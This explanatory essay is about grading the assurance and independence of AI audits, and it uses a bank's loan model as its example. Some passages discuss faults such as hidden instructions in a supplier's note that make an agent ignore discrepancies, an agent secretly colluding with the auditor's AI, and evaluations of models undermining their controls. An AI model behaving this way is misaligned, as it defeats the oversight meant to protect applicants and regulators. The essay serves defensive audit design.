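The bank's software could change the application before the model reads it. If someone earns $45,000 and the software enters $35,000, the audited model may correctly refuse the application based on the lower income. All three methods would still confirm that the audited model produced the refusal from the input it received. To discover the error, the applicant needs a copy or hash of that input.

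Staff or other software could change the decision after the model makes it, so the auditor also has to compare the model's output with the letter the applicant received.

The model could also be wrong. If it refuses every part-time worker, the bank can still produce a valid proof that the model made each refusal. The auditor has to look for such errors by testing the model and examining its decisions.

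Cryptography can help with part of that examination. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system by Toreini and others that calculates fairness measures from encrypted records, so outsiders can check the result without seeing the model or the data. The bank could use something similar to prove that it approved 70% of men and 66% of women. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that gap is legal, based on why it exists and what the law permits.

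## Judging how much an audit has established

Two auditors can both report that the bank's log is complete, even if one only read the log and the other compared it with 299 letters from applicants. An *assurance level* is a stated degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor could check, and it helps a relying party tell such reports apart. It describes the audit, not the system, so an auditor can conclude with high assurance that a system is unsafe.

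Two schemes published in 2026 rate audits by different criteria. Brundage and colleagues consider how much of a company the auditor saw and for how long. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider how independent the auditor was and who could have altered the evidence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for audits of leading AI developers. The costs are loose estimates.

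| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Practices that differ from the documents; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, staff interviews, samples of training logs | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Hidden systems; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
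| 3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

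Only levels 3 and 4 address deliberate deception. A level 1 auditor takes the operator's statements largely at face value. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the operator's tests and checks that the deployed model is the one it examined. But it assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that the operator isn't actively deceiving it. So *f*, the chance that a non-compliant operator gets a good report, can stay high at both levels if the operator is willing to lie.

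Level 3 would expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. They based level 4 partly on arms control, in which each side assumes the other may cheat. They recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Spread over 100,000 applications, the cost to the bank would be $3 to $6 per application for a level 1 audit and at least $10 for a level 2 audit. Auditing a single loan model would probably cost less than auditing an AI developer.

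### Pilots since January 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

They count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR has since tried broader assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, over a four-week assessment period. METR also reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Such an attack tests the safeguards themselves, which a review of the company's documents cannot do.

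In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for evaluators to have full control over what they write and no other significant business with the companies. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four evaluators the company chose: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine the methods used to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

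OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

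In length and access, Apollo's pilot resembles a level 2 audit limited to a few questions, while Transluce's is closer to level 1. METR had broader access at Anthropic, similar to an employee's. But level 3 would also require several years of monitoring, authority to examine any system, payment from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

### Grading independence

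Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit three separate grades from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the auditor's AI and the audited system share? | Who could have altered the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operator reviews itself | The same model, tools and hosting | The AI system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The operator or its supplier, who control the log |
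| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | At most a cloud host | Nobody after the event, because a witness holds fingerprints, but the first entry could be false |
| 3 | A regulator or another third party appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No AI components; the auditor also uses fixed checks that it can repeat without the operator | Only someone who can defeat the attestation |

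If the operator will not disclose its technology, the second grade cannot exceed 1. A check that a person repeats by hand gets a 3 because it uses none of the system's AI. The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an operator that wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. If a regulator appointed the auditor, but the auditor used the operator's model to read the system's account of itself, the grades would be 3, 0 and 0, so the audit would get a 0.

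*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar rule for the stages of an AI system's life, such as its design and use. Each stage gets a rating from 1 to 4, and the overall rating is the lowest of these. A 1 means the auditor had too little access to judge, while a 2 means it had enough access and found that the system fell below the industry's basic expectations. If a bank withheld documents about one stage and clearly failed another, its overall rating would be 1, so a reader who saw only that number would miss the failure.

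### When the auditor has the same blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful if it notices what the first one missed. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that people working independently had written from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Later researchers explained that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with no code in common tend to fail on the same ones. AI reviewers may have more in common than those programs did, including the same underlying model.

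Let *n* be the number of reviewers and *r* the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's, while 1 means they all miss the same things. The reviewers are then worth about as much as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine reviewers whose judgments have a pairwise correlation (*r*) of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.3.

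Ghanem and Al-Bander took this example from an experiment in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine AI models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 questions with the majority view of 100 people. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander got 0.44 by working backwards from "about two" independent votes.

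All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. This is good evidence that AI reviewers can share mistakes. It is weak evidence of how many mistakes today's AI auditors would share, because the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, and because judging sentences is different from auditing.

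The correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often every reviewer on a panel misses the same fault. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two both miss about 4.9%. Taiko Toeda, who repeated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, showed that the share all nine miss could be 4.6% or only 0.9%. The higher figure applies if some faults are undetectable to every reviewer, and the lower one if faults only vary in difficulty. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three to find out which is closer.

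A different kind of check may be more useful to the bank than another AI reviewer. If the bank's model accepts forged payslips, nine similar models may accept them too, but a clerk who phones the employer could discover the forgery.

### What the grades predict

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well different audits would work on an invented AI agent that compares invoices with orders and deliveries. They considered four faults:

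1. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent ignore a discrepancy.
2. Someone submits a duplicate invoice with a different payee.
3. The operator rewrites the log afterwards.
4. The agent secretly coordinates with the auditor's AI.

In one design, the company's internal audit team uses the agent's own model family to check logs that the supplier controls. The team finds and reports 5.9% of the first two kinds of fault and none of the last two, because the calculation assumes that the last two leave no usable trace without a tamper-evident log. An external auditor with different technology and attested records finds and reports at least 77.3% of each kind of fault.

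These figures follow from assumed parameters. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the agent and a reviewer from the same model family each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. The reviewer then catches only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its reviewer catches, so the team reports 5.9% of the faults the agent missed.

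Under other plausible assumptions, the 5.9% could range from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the 77.3% could fall to 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating the numbers as detection rates for real systems. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors would find by themselves.

| Audit | Grades for control, technology and evidence | Overall grade | Modelled detection of the hardest fault |
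|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, supplier's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, supplier's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| External firm, another supplier's model, witnessed log | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
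| External firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

On these assumptions, hiring an outside firm achieves little if the firm uses the same kind of model as the system it audits. An internal team with different technology and better records does almost six times as well. But this result depends on assuming that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. If managers suppressed nearly everything, the team's better technology would hardly matter.

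#### Objections to using the lowest grade

Ghanem and Al-Bander have reservations about their own rule. The lowest grade hides large differences, since two audits in the table have an overall grade of 1, but one detects 0% of the hardest fault and the other detects 51.6%. It can also put audits in the wrong order, since the internal audit that detects 51.6% gets a lower grade than the external one that detects 45.8%.

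The three scales also have no common unit. Nobody has shown that a 2 for control is equivalent to a 2 for evidence. Splitting one step on a single scale into two would change some overall grades even if the audits stayed the same.

Averaging the three grades would be worse than taking the lowest. The average overstates how well an audit would detect the hardest fault in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overstates less often than taking the lowest and ranks audits slightly better, but it understates more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade because it is easy to read and shows which part of the audit is weakest. They want auditors to publish all three grades beside it.

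A relying party should therefore treat the overall grade as a warning and use the three separate grades to compare audits. The case for publishing the separate grades doesn't depend on the assumed detection rates, because the grades are facts about the audit that an outsider can check.

### Three audits of the bank

Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote their scheme for AI agents. They consider a conventional audit enough for a model that only scores applications and leaves the decisions to a human. The bank's model makes the decisions itself, so the scheme is still useful here, although the scheme's second grade matters less if the auditor uses no AI.

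Consider three designs:

1. **Internal audit.** The bank's audit team uses the same AI model that decides the loans to review the bank's own log. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. Brundage and colleagues would not give this audit even level 1, because they do not consider internal auditors independent enough.
2. **Hired firm.** The bank pays an outside firm, which uses another supplier's model to review a witnessed log. The firm also collects letters from 299 applicants on a credit bureau's list. The grades are 2, 2 and 2.
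3. **Appointed auditor.** A regulator chooses and pays the auditor. Every decision has an attestation, the log has a witness, and applicants on the credit bureau's list give the auditor copies of their records. The auditor checks them with its own simple program. The grades are 3, 3 and 3.

| Claim | Internal audit | Hired firm | Appointed auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited model decides every application | Not supported | Not supported, because the bank could log a false model name from the start | Supported for the decisions checked, unless someone forged the attestations |
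| The log is complete | Not supported | Supported, within the limits of the sample | Supported, within the limits of the sample |
| The decisions follow the lending rules | Weakly supported, though the team could find breaches | Supported for rules that anyone can recalculate | Supported for rules that anyone can recalculate |

Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 greatly strengthens the first claim but adds little to the second, because the grades measure independence and not whether the sample is large enough. Both outside auditors test completeness with the same number of applicants, so they are equally likely to miss the 400 people left out of the log.

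The auditor should therefore grade each claim separately and state the smallest problem it would probably have found. For example, the hired firm could report grade 2 for completeness, with a 95% chance of detecting a gap of 1% or more. For the first claim, it should report that it had no evidence from outside the bank's control.

The hired firm's AI could also look for signs of unfair treatment, but people would still have to interpret those signs. Ghanem and Al-Bander require that a named person issue the audit's conclusion and have the authority to withhold it.

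### When a result expires

If the auditor established that the bank followed its income rule in March, that finding still holds after the system is updated in April. But a relying party usually wants to know about future decisions too, and the March finding supports predictions about them only while the system stays the same.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse or drop a level when one of them changes materially. A company can keep the same model and still change the system's behaviour by editing its instructions, relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some requests to another model.

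Different changes at the bank would affect different claims:

| Change | The audited model decides every application | The log is complete | The decisions follow the lending rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank retrains the model | Lapses | Stands | Lapses |
| The bank edits the software that prepares applications for the model | Stands | Stands | Lapses |
| The bank starts taking telephone applications through a separate system | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses for telephone applications |
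| The bank adopts a new version of its lending rules | Stands | Stands | Lapses |

This assumes the changes do not alter the logging software. An auditor that recalculates the income rule for every decision can maintain its finding on that rule through all four changes, provided it uses the current rules and receives the telephone applications.

An audit's grade can also fall even if the bank changes nothing. If the hired firm replaced its AI with the bank's model, its second grade would drop from 2 to 0. If researchers learned to forge the chip's signatures easily, the appointed auditor's attestations would no longer justify a 3 for evidence.

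Attestation would reveal any change to the model, even one that affects no decisions. To avoid repeating the whole audit after every change, the auditor could run old applications through both versions and count how many decisions differ. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certificate.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the auditor lets a result stand if an update alters no more than 1% of decisions. If the bank updates the model every week, the updates could alter up to 52% of decisions in a year without any of them exceeding the limit. The auditor should compare each new version with the one it audited, not with last week's.

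The auditor does not need to check everything equally often. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of the system's behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators inside AI companies work continuously, so that they can follow changes and check whether the company has fixed earlier problems. Evaluators who work continuously also get to know the company's staff better, and so could become less willing to criticise.

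### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can become rituals that leave people reassured but not much better informed. Auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of its work, and the organisation may reshape its work to make it easier to audit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a modern risk of this kind. The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, suggests that public bodies reduce risk through independent testing and logging. A team could record both measures and lower its risk score even if the testers used the same model as the system and the operator could rewrite the logs, an arrangement that Ghanem and Al-Bander would score 0.

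The grades that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose could also become an empty ritual. A company that provides verification services has already given itself a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander report this only as an example, because nobody independent assigned the grades. They also acknowledge that a high grade for a badly designed audit amounts only to "well-attested irrelevance".

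Power's criticism is strongest against audits that examine only policies and procedures. It is weaker against an auditor who compares applicants' letters with the log, because a decision missing from the log can be evidence against the bank however good its paperwork looks. The trial in Gujarat supports both sides, because audits there were unreliable under the old terms but improved under the new ones.

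Audits also need someone to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the companies' decisions. If the bank's regulator never acted on a bad report, a better grade for the audit's independence would not help any applicant.

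The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different worry in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that targets and detailed reporting duties can distort professional work, because people concentrate on what others measure instead of the work's purpose. The bank might, for instance, replace a lending officer's judgement about an unusual applicant with a minimum income, because an auditor can check whether applicants meet it. The audit result would improve, but some applicants who could afford a loan would no longer get one.

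O'Neill wanted accountability to come from people with enough time and expertise to judge the work and report on it independently. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they warn against audits becoming "a checkbox exercise" and want auditors to choose their own measures and change an audit's scope when new problems emerge. Their scheme still leaves a gap, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which finds no earlier proposal to audit whether a company's staff understand their own AI systems.

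An auditor can also use judgement to excuse a client. The bank's auditor could limit this by using a program to check the income rule and asking two experienced lending officers from outside the bank to review 50 borderline refusals separately. If the officers disagreed about ten of the 50, the auditor should publish that number instead of forcing a single verdict. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter similarly calls on companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ.
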